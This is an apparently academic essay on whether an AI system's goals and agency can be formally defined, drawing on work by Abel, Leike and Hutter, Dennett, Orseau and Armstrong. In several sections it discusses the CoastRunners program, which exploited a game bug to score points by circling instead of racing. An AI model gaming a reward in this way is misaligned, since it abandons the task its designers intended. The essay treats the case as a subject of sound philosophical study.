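Abel and colleagues argue that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a reference frame. Each of their four conditions for agency requires a choice that the system doesn't determine, and these four choices make up the frame.

We first have to choose a boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. With a learning program, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only around the last few layers. The computer scientist Nan Jiang has shown that this choice can change mathematical quantities such as the best policy.

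We also need a way to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. Researchers can make this more exact with a causal model, a list of variables and which ones affect which. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Zachary Kenton and his co-authors define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if it knew its decisions affected the world differently. They note that their method's results depend on which variables the model includes. If we model only the temperature and the switch, the switching seems to originate in the thermostat, but if we add the person who set the dial, we might trace it back to that person.

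The condition about goals is the hardest, because every system's behavior fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that assigns 0 to every outcome makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behavior. We therefore need a standard for which goals are meaningful. A lenient standard would accept "set the temperature to 20" as the goal of the broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. A stricter standard might require that mentioning a goal help us predict what the device does. The thermostat would not meet that standard, because "the output is always 20" predicts its behavior just as well.

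Finally, we have to choose what counts as adaptation. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder, which is adaptive if any response to the environment counts. But it always responds to the same reading in the same way, so it wouldn't meet a stricter definition that requires the rule for responding to change.

The broken thermostat isn't adaptive by either of these standards, which shows a limit of the argument. Abel and colleagues give good reasons to think many systems are agents in some frames but not others. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but this doesn't follow. Physicists treat observers moving at different constant velocities as equals because the same laws hold for all of them. There is no similar reason to treat a frame in which rocks have goals as equal to one in which they don't. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are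 defensible, and suggest predictive power as one candidate.

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave to later work both an exact definition of a frame and a proof that agency depends on it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) offers a definition of roughly this kind. Its parameters are the observer's choices, including what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, and how far ahead to look. Once these are fixed, a system is an agent if it can keep itself within safe conditions, its large-scale features are stable enough to behave like objects, and its actions can change what happens outside it. The paper compares systems only under matched choices, much as we compare the speeds of two cars by measuring both relative to the road.

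*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) speculates about a simpler condition, that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. Empowerment measures how much a system's outputs can affect what it later observes, and plasticity measures how much its observations can affect its outputs. But the paper proves that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. So by this condition, if a thermostat is an agent, the room is too. The result is exact, but it doesn't determine whether the thermostat or the room is pursuing a goal.

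Some biologists and philosophers deny that we are free to choose the boundary. One formal way to draw it is a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once we know their values, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that such tools are meaningful only after we have identified a living organization that maintains itself. A cell, for instance, makes the membrane that encloses it. This is a plausible answer for cells, but it doesn't help with thermostats or AI systems, which don't build themselves.

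### Velocity, entropy and program length

Many relative quantities have exact definitions. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30 meters per second is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither number is the real velocity, but this doesn't make velocity vague. Physicists can convert one into the other because, as *No classical particle limit for massless quanta* (2026) states, for any two frames that move steadily there is exactly one transformation from the first to the second. At very high speeds, the rule is no longer simple addition. If the train moves at 60 percent of the speed of light and an object inside moves forward at 60 percent relative to the train, an observer on the ground measures the object's speed as about 88 percent, not 120.

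Entropy is relative to something more like an observer's interests. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what we have measured, so it depends on which variables we measure. The physicist Edwin Jaynes illustrated this in "The Gibbs Paradox" (1992) with two imaginary kinds of argon. Nobody can tell them apart until someone discovers whifnium, a made-up substance that dissolves only one of them.

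Suppose a partition in a box separates a mole of one kind of argon from a mole of the other, at the same pressure, and we remove the partition. The entropy stays the same for someone who treats all argon as the same, but for someone who distinguishes the two kinds, it rises by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. At 27°C, a person with whifnium could have used the mixing to do up to about 3,460 joules of work, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five meters. To someone who didn't know about the two kinds, this would look like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics.

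Jaynes concluded that entropy belongs to a system together with a choice of variables, not to the system alone. Once we fix the variables, the entropy has a definite value, and engineers still use it to design power stations. If one person distinguishes two kinds of gas and another doesn't, the first can work out the entropy that the second will assign, but the second lacks the information to do the reverse.

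Kolmogorov complexity measures the simplicity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the choice of a universal machine, one that can run any program. No exact rule converts complexity in one language to complexity in another, but the difference is limited. Suppose an interpreter for language B can be written in language A in 4,000 bits. Any string with a short program in B then has a program in A that is at most 4,000 bits longer, made up of the interpreter followed by the B program. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar limit in the other direction. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine shifts every string's complexity by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines but not on the string.

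This is more useful for larger objects. The 4,000-bit constant is less than half a percent of a complexity of a million bits, but 40 times a complexity of 100 bits. Someone who wants a particular short string to count as simple can choose a language in which it does.

### A measure of intelligence with no such limit

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the average reward it collects across every environment a computer program could produce. Simpler environments count for more, by the same halving rule as in AIXI. The score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure.

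The measure is precise once we choose a machine, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can change the scores almost completely. Suppose that in one environment, an agent gets a reward of 1 forever if its first action is good and 0 forever if it is bad. We can choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. An agent that takes the good action then scores above 0.999, and one that takes the bad action scores below 0.001, however well either performs in other environments. If AIXI would take the bad action under our original machine, its score under the new one is among the lowest of any agent.

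This is possible even though the invariance theorem limits how far program lengths can shift, because the weights depend exponentially on the lengths. Making every ordinary program 10 bits longer is a tiny change in complexity, but it divides the weight of every ordinary environment by 1,024. An eccentric environment with a very short program can then outweigh all the rest. The limit on lengths still holds, but it doesn't usefully constrain a score that can only vary between 0 and 1.

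Leike and Hutter also show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any set of rules. They add an environment that looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent obeys, but gives zero reward forever after its first disobedience. Suppose AIXI gives this environment 10 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, or about 91 percent of the total. Disobeying can then earn a reward of at most 1 in the remaining 9 percent of cases, so its expected reward is at most 0.09. If the expected reward for obeying is 0.2, AIXI obeys. Because an obedient agent sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary mixture, it never gets evidence that it could disobey without being punished. With the right machine, the measured intelligence of the policy "do nothing" can be as close as we like to the maximum.

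Prediction doesn't have this problem. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whether or not its prediction was right, so it can use its mistakes to correct a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter note that changing the machine therefore changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. An agent, by contrast, learns only about the actions it takes.

The eccentric machines are hard to rule out. Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on a standard machine only moves the problem to choosing the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) still credits Legg and Hutter with showing that an abstract measure of intelligence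 is possible in principle, but doubts that anyone will prove interesting general properties of it that don't depend on such choices.

Dependence on an observer therefore doesn't prevent a precise definition, since even Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has one. But it can prevent agreement about particular cases. Observers who measure different velocities for the same object can convert between them, and disagreement about a string's Kolmogorov complexity is limited, but Legg-Hutter intelligence has neither a conversion rule nor a limit on disagreement. So we need to know whether goals are most like velocity, Kolmogorov complexity or Legg-Hutter intelligence.

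### How far descriptions of goals can differ

If we already know an agent's preferences, we can convert between any two utility scales that represent them, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves only the zero point and unit to choose.

If we know only how a system behaves, there seems to be no limit to the beliefs and goals a theorist can attribute to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but not what it believes or wants. The theorist explains the behavior by describing an imaginary environment and an event that counts as success. If the system's policy maximizes the chance that success occurs at least once in that environment, the theorist may treat the system as believing it is there and trying to succeed. The imaginary environment needn't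 resemble the real one.

McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy, however pointless, there is an environment and a goal for which it is the only best policy. The proof uses an environment in which the system can never succeed once it deviates from that policy. The broken thermostat, for example, acts optimally if any output other than 20 would make success permanently impossible. Leike and Hutter used essentially the same threat to control AIXI. A random policy can never be the only best one, because it can at best tie with the deterministic policies it mixes.

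The result counts against identifying agents only by whether their behavior is optimal for some goal, because everything deterministic would pass. It also shows that the rival descriptions differ by more than a change of units. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail forever" can both fit a working thermostat, and no formula converts one into the other. McGregor and colleagues point out that the classical theorems about utility differ in this respect.

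They suspect that explaining a real system with the second kind of belief will rarely, if ever, be useful. But their framework doesn't yet include a way to tell which descriptions are better, and they think accounting for an agent's limited memory and computing power may provide one.

### Dennett's stances and patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something has goals if treating it as having them is useful for predicting what it will do. He distinguished three strategies for making such predictions. We take the physical stance when we predict from the thing's makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume it will work as designed. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

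In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a person and a Martian who knows the position of every particle but has no concept of belief or desire. They overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation and can't understand how the person made it without one.

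In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered the objection that the wants and beliefs are just a convenient fiction. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between blocks of ten black and ten white, except that 10 dots are the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes only a little more than 100 bits, because ten bits are enough to say where each exception is. If each dot's color were random, there would almost certainly be no shorter description.

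On this view, whether a pattern exists is not up to us, but we do choose which data to describe and how many errors to accept in return for a simpler rule. The husband's movements as seen from across the street, for example, are different data from the positions of his atoms. One observer might describe the dots with a very simple rule and many exceptions, another with a more complicated rule and fewer exceptions, and Dennett would say that both patterns exist. He likewise concluded that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person, each with some errors, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right.

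Dennett's test rules out the trivial goals. To say that the broken thermostat believes it must always output 20, we have to describe its output and then add a belief and a goal. This is longer than describing the output alone, so attributing a goal to the thermostat doesn't compress the description.

### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two ways of predicting a system. A "device" model specifies directly how the system responds to its inputs. An "agent" model specifies a goal and predicts the actions that would achieve it. Each class contains many models, and an observer takes a weighted average of the predictions within each class. The observer starts by giving the two classes equal probability, then updates according to how probable each class made the system's actual behavior.

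In the experiment, a triangle moves through a simple maze containing four balloons of different colors. A device chooses each move from its previous move and what is directly in front of it, so there are about 280 trillion possible deterministic rules. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest path and sometimes makes mistakes. The scores below measure how poorly each class, devices or agents, predicted the moves, so lower is better. A difference of 2.3 points makes the class with the lower score ten times as probable as the other.

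| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results are mostly what one would hope for. Running in circles is classified as the behavior of a device, by a factor of more than 200 million. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still looks purposeful, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple set of reactions would be unlikely to get there. A triangle that followed the walls is classified as a device, although we might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid them.

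The observer still makes several choices, some of which matter more than others. The choice of equal starting odds matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose we start with only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the triangle is an agent. After it goes straight to the magenta balloon, we put the chance at about 49 percent, compared with more than 99 percent if we had started with equal odds. After the longer trip to the blue balloon, we put it at 99 percent.

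The observer's choice of models can matter much more. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned before reaching it and went to a different one. The device models scored 64.5. Agent models that kept a single goal scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device by about a trillion to one. Agent models that could change their goal partway scored 30.3, so the same movements looked like those of an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

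We could try to avoid this choice by allowing every possible program as a device model, but some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so they are effectively agents. By the invariance theorem, describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most the length of the planner. That length depends on the programming language, and in a language where planning takes a single short command, the distinction between agents and devices would almost disappear. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing device programs that take a long time to run. Everything may then start to look like an agent, because agent models aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, so they also suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals. The observer has to decide how large that penalty should be.

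The observer also has to choose the system's boundary, because the test starts from a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

Even so, the choices matter much less for some systems than for others. A falling stone is easy to predict with physics, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. In contrast, describing the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Most reasonable changes of language would leave a large gap between the two descriptions. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set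 temperature" are about equally simple. A small difference in convention can decide which counts as simpler, as it can when comparing the complexity of short strings. This probably explains why people who agree about how a thermostat works still disagree about whether it is an agent.

A large gap in favor of the agent description doesn't determine which goal the agent has. "Win at Go" and "win at Go until 2030" fit every game before 2030 equally well, and the second is only a few words longer. We can prefer the first because it is simpler, but a change of language could reverse a difference that small. The observer's choices could therefore change which goal we attribute to the Go network, but they are unlikely to change whether we attribute one at all.

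## Whether having a goal involves standards of success and error

In Orseau and colleagues' maze, the triangle that took a roundabout route to a balloon looks clumsy if its goal was to reach the balloon, but it made no mistake if its goal was to tour the maze on the way. A similar doubt arises about trained programs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It exploited a bug to earn a high score by crashing around in circles instead of finishing the course. We could say it failed at racing or succeeded at scoring points.

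A system with a goal can fail to achieve it, so a definition of "goal" has to distinguish failing at one goal from succeeding at another. Mass doesn't raise this problem, because a stone can't have the wrong mass. Knowledge and meaning raise it because beliefs can be false and, as Kripke pointed out, people are disposed to misuse words they understand. If standards of success are what make a concept hard to formalize, goals belong with knowledge and meaning.

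### The normativity condition

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gave the account of agency that Abel and colleagues later adapted. In the 2009 account, an agent must have a boundary, be an active source of action, and regulate its interaction with its surroundings according to a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues call the third requirement the normativity condition, and for simple systems they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. A bacterium can fail to meet its norm by not reaching food, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

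The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease show why the condition about norms is needed. The person's own body produces the movements, but they don't respond to any norm, and we don't count them as actions. A kitten being warmed by its mother shows that a norm isn't enough. The kitten's body requires a certain temperature, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

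Barandiaran and colleagues also require the norm to come from the system itself, not from an observer's standards. A thermostat probably wouldn't qualify, because its owner chooses the target of 20 degrees. So we need a way to find a system's own norm by studying the system.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal the standard

Armstrong and Mindermann show that watching what a system does isn't enough to identify its goal, even for someone who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A planner and reward function fit the person if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the person's actual policy.

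Suppose Ben sets his alarm for 7 every evening, then switches it off every morning and sleeps until 8. At least four descriptions fit him:

| Description | What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To be up by 7 | Sensibly, but with too much weight on the next few minutes |
| Rational | Whatever he actually does at each moment | He takes the action he wants most |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of whatever he does | He takes the action he wants least |
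| Indifferent | Nothing | He follows fixed habits |

Ben fails every morning on the ordinary description, never fails on the rational one, and always does the worst thing he could by his own standard on the anti-rational one. On the indifferent one, he has nothing to fail at. The backward chess player in the earlier example had a false belief about the rules, but the anti-rational Ben doesn't need any false beliefs because his planning is reversed.

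Any reward function fits any policy, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the policy. This is a problem for a program that is supposed to learn what someone wants and then help. Whatever the program does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behavior and under which the program falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

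Scientists often deal with this kind of freedom by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and their main result is that this doesn't help. Suppose the simplest pair that fits Ben takes 1,000,000 bits to specify. Running its planner on its reward function gives Ben's complete policy. To turn the policy into the rational description, we add two short instructions, "give 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to every other action" and "choose the action with the highest reward". If these steps add 300 bits, the rational description takes at most 1,000,300 bits. Similar steps produce the anti-rational and indifferent descriptions, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits Ben.

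The ordinary description is probably much longer, because it has to specify how large each of Ben's errors is. Psychologists have found, for example, that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would include many such quantities. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ordinary description is longer but present this as a conjecture, because proving it would require an exact definition of a reasonable description.

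Another result doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse both the planner and every reward in the ordinary description, the two changes cancel out. The new description fits Ben equally well and is only a few bits longer or shorter, but in it he wants the opposite of what we thought. Those few bits could still matter, because the rule halves a description's probability for every extra bit. But which description gets the advantage may depend on whether the programming language has a basic command for maximizing rewards or for minimizing costs.

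The argument assumes a reasonable language, one that can express steps such as reversing a sign briefly. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the ordinary description of Ben, but they would have to know the right description first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

We could choose between these descriptions of Ben by adding an assumption about people's planning or rewards that doesn't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose options that are better for them more often, and equally good options equally often. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent descriptions. But it also means that any mistake Ben makes regularly counts as a preference, which would suggest that he wants to oversleep. To recover the ordinary description, we might add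 that people care about things like getting to work on time, and not about each movement for its own sake. People constantly make such judgments about one another and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

Evidence from inside the system could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with a hand that only one other possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. If we could read her decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 50 percent, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50 percent. But we would first have to know that a certain state of her brain stands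 for her chance of winning, which brings back the problem of meaning.

### Standards from selection history

Measuring what a state correlates with isn't enough to find out what it stands for, because a correlation can't be mistaken. Suppose a smoke alarm has sounded 100 times, 10 because of a fire and 90 because of burnt toast. In Shannon's theory, the sound carries the information that there is a 10 percent chance of a fire, and that information is equally accurate every time. We can call the 90 soundings caused by toast false alarms only if we add that the alarm is supposed to detect fires.

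Signaling games, a simple model of communication, have the same limitation. A sender observes something and sends a signal, which a receiver uses to decide what to do. If the meaning of a signal is whatever the receiver can infer from it, a lie that the receiver sees through is no different from a true statement. Engineers who use Shannon's theory count transmission errors, but only because they have already decided that the message received should match the message sent.

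Philosophers have looked for a fact of nature that could set the standard of success in place of the engineers' decision. Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in papers from the 1990s, proposed natural selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but hearts exist today because pumping helped animals survive and leave descendants. The sound made no difference. On this view, pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed to perform it. Applied to brain states, the same idea implies that they represent whatever selection shaped them to track.

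Appealing to the past improves on correlation because it gives us a standard that a present-day heart can fail to meet. But it doesn't always give us a single standard. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving spots, and this behavior evolved because the spots were usually flies. Suppose someone rolls a lead pellet past a frog and the frog swallows it. Neander thought the frog's brain represents something small, dark and moving, so in this case it is right, while on Millikan's view it represents food, so it is wrong. The two philosophers could agree on the whole evolutionary history of frogs and still disagree about whether this frog has made a mistake.

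The other well-known difficulty is Davidson's swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact physical copy of a living man. The copy's heart pumps like anyone else's. But it has no evolutionary history, so on a strict reading of the theory the heart has no function, and the copy has no goals even while he walks to a restaurant and orders lunch. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. The case is too improbable to have much practical importance, but it suggests that selection explains how hearts came to have a function without explaining what a function is.

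In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) reject the approach for related reasons. They object that it applies only to things that natural selection has shaped, and that it makes meaning depend on the past instead of on how a system works now. The first objection is weaker if we extend the theory to trained programs, since training also keeps whatever has worked. Training rewarded the CoastRunners program for points, so under the extended theory the program was probably doing what it was supposed to do when it went around in circles.

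### Standards from survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the standard in a system's present circumstances. They count information about the environment as meaningful if the system needs it to keep existing. To test this, they scramble the correlations between system and environment and see whether the system does worse later.

Their examples are a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. If we exchange rocks between fields, about as many will be intact a year later, so what a rock's state reveals about its field isn't meaningful to it. If we move a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean with cool air above it, it will be about as strong after an hour. But if we move the birds to random forests, they can't find the food they hid, and more of them die.

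They measure how well a system is surviving by its entropy, meaning here how widely the probabilities are spread over the states it could be in. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms are alive, so a bacterium is likely to stay alive only if its entropy is low.

The method can also separate the meaningful part of the information from the rest. In one model, five locations lie in a row, and food is equally likely to be at any of them. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one location away. Knowing the food's exact location takes 2.32 bits. But if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, the right end or in between. These three possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and Shannon's formula gives 1.37 bits. We could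 scramble the remaining 0.95 bits without affecting the agent's survival.

This theory can describe a kind of error. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would live longer if someone scrambled its information, so the information has negative value. However, this identifies a harmful way of using information, not a particular mistake. Suppose squirrels empty 1 in 20 of a bird's hiding places. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content of a brain state as the probabilities of different conditions in the forest when the bird is in that state. The bird's memory of a hiding place therefore means roughly "95 percent likely to contain food", and it isn't wrong when the bird finds the place empty, which is the same problem the smoke alarm raised.

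A harder problem is that many goals have nothing to do with survival. A Pacific salmon swims back to the river where it hatched, spawns and dies. It would probably live longer if it couldn't find the river, so the theory treats its sense of direction like the mutant bacterium's sense of food. We could treat the whole population of salmon as the system, since the population does need the information, but then we would be choosing the system to get the answer we want. A Go program goes on existing whether it wins or loses, so on this theory information about the board is meaningless to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that almost any goal requires a system to survive for a while, but we can't work out what the other goals are from that.

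They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of survival, the system's boundary and the time period. A system can also keep its entropy low while becoming a different thing. Humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might count as having survived. They suggest choosing the boundary and time period that maximize the amount of meaningful information, which would reduce the scientist's freedom, but they leave this for later work.

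Barandiaran and colleagues also derive norms from survival, without a formula. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart, so it ought to do this for its own sake, whatever an observer thinks. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends a version of this view. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, agree that such norms don't depend on an observer. They contrast organisms with pendulums that affect one another. We can model the pendulums as making inferences about each other, but they consider this "only a description". Like the earlier proposal about boundaries, this account works at best for organisms and not for existing AI systems.

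### Moral standards and the word "intentionally"

Everyday talk about what people are trying to do may also depend on moral standards, which would be even harder to put in a formula. The best-known evidence comes from Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. He randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits. The program will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms or helps the environment as expected.

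Among people who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. If the two groups were the same size, those percentages represent 32 and 9 people out of 39 in each group.

In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77 percent of readers said he did so intentionally. When it took soldiers out of the line of fire, 30 percent said so. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. *The Knobe Effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with other stories, cultures and age groups.

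The experiments are good evidence that people apply the word "intentionally" partly on moral grounds, but it is less clear whether morality is part of the concept. Knobe later reported that Adams and Steadman accepted his finding about ordinary language but were cautious about what people's use of a word can show. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, object that Knobe interpreted his results using an abstract summary of the chairman's story that differs significantly from what participants read.

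The results show much less about goals. Knobe didn't ask anyone whether harming the environment was the chairman's goal, and in both stories his goal was clearly profit. People can consistently say that he harmed the environment intentionally and that he wasn't trying to harm it. He succeeded by his own standard in both stories, because the program made money. People blamed him by a different, moral standard, which a technical definition of "goal" can probably leave out.

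### Norms that already have exact definitions

A concept that involves standards of success and error can still be defined formally. Logicians have done this for valid proofs. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a listed rule. Suppose a student argues that the street gets wet whenever it rains, that the street is wet, and that it has therefore rained. A computer can find the line where the student made an error.

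Probability theory also has an exact standard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will rain and a 60 percent chance that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. Nobody whose probabilities obey the usual rules can be led into a certain loss in this way.

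Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can serve as a standard for preferences. One condition rules out circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Someone with these preferences might pay a cent for each exchange and end up with the original drink and three cents less. People often don't meet the conditions, but the conditions still specify exactly what counts as a violation.

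The presence of a standard is weak evidence about where goals belong, since some concepts with standards have been formalized successfully. The source of the standard matters more. Logicians stipulate the rules of proof, and a proof is valid or invalid relative to those rules. To decide whether a person has made a mistake, we also have to find out which rules they are following. For example, some mathematicians refuse to assume that every statement is either true or false. If one of them rejects a standard proof, she may have missed a valid step, or she may be correctly following stricter rules. Both sets of rules are exact, but we can't tell from the rules alone which set she is following.

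The same question arises about preferences. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. He also asked them to choose between an 11 percent chance of one million and a 10 percent chance of five million, and many of the same people prefer the chance of five million.

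No utility function for money fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning a million has a utility of 1 and winning five million has a utility of u, the first choice requires 1 > 0.1u + 0.89, so u < 1.1. The second requires 0.1u > 0.11, so u > 1.1.

These people may be making a mistake, or they may care about something besides money. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million could feel much worse than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing. If we count these as two different outcomes, the choices no longer violate the conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the problem, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. But if we can always divide outcomes more finely, nobody violates the conditions, just as Ben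 makes no mistakes under the rational description, in which he wants exactly what he does.

A definition of "goal" can therefore include an exact standard of success, as decision theory does once someone has specified the outcomes and their utilities. In CoastRunners, the designers' intention and the score are two different standards, but neither establishes what the trained program was aiming at. The score was equally high whether the program circled because it was pursuing points or because training had left it with a habit of circling in that part of the course.

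## Whether goals can be defined by what a system would do in other conditions

One way to find out why the CoastRunners program went around in circles would be to move the objects that give points. If the program went after them, it was probably pursuing points. If it kept circling in the old place, it had only a habit. Many definitions of goals rely on the same idea, that a system's goal can be identified by what it would do if something disturbed it or its surroundings.

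Claims about what a system would do in conditions other than the actual ones are called counterfactuals. A definition of goals that uses them has to specify a range of conditions, because no system succeeds in all of them. A thermostat can't hold a room at 20 degrees if the house is on fire, but we don't conclude that it had some other goal. Someone has to decide which failures count, and most attempts to define goals this way have had difficulty with that decision.

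### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known early attempt came out of the Second World War. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. If the aircraft flies at 100 meters per second and the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, the gunner has to aim two kilometers ahead.

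Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to make purpose respectable in science again. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, was distrusted because it seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. Their account avoids this by explaining purpose through negative feedback. A purposeful machine detects how far it is from the goal now, and this error controls its next movement so as to reduce the error. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. A clock doesn't, because it moves toward no final condition, and neither does a gun, which people can fire at random as easily as at a target.

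Rosenblueth and colleagues could also describe how such machines fail. Suppose a machine is 8 degrees off course and each correction is half the size of the error. The error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine overshoots to 12 degrees off on the other side, then swings back to 18, then 27. They noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback. This was a promising start by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, because a definition of purpose had led to a hypothesis about the brain.

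Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. But they also counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. The two claims are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike is enough feedback. They also admitted that their definition of purposeful behavior, as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, was vague. They defended it by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary action is a physiological fact, since someone who picks up a glass chooses to drink, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order.

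### Taylor's objections and the missing goal

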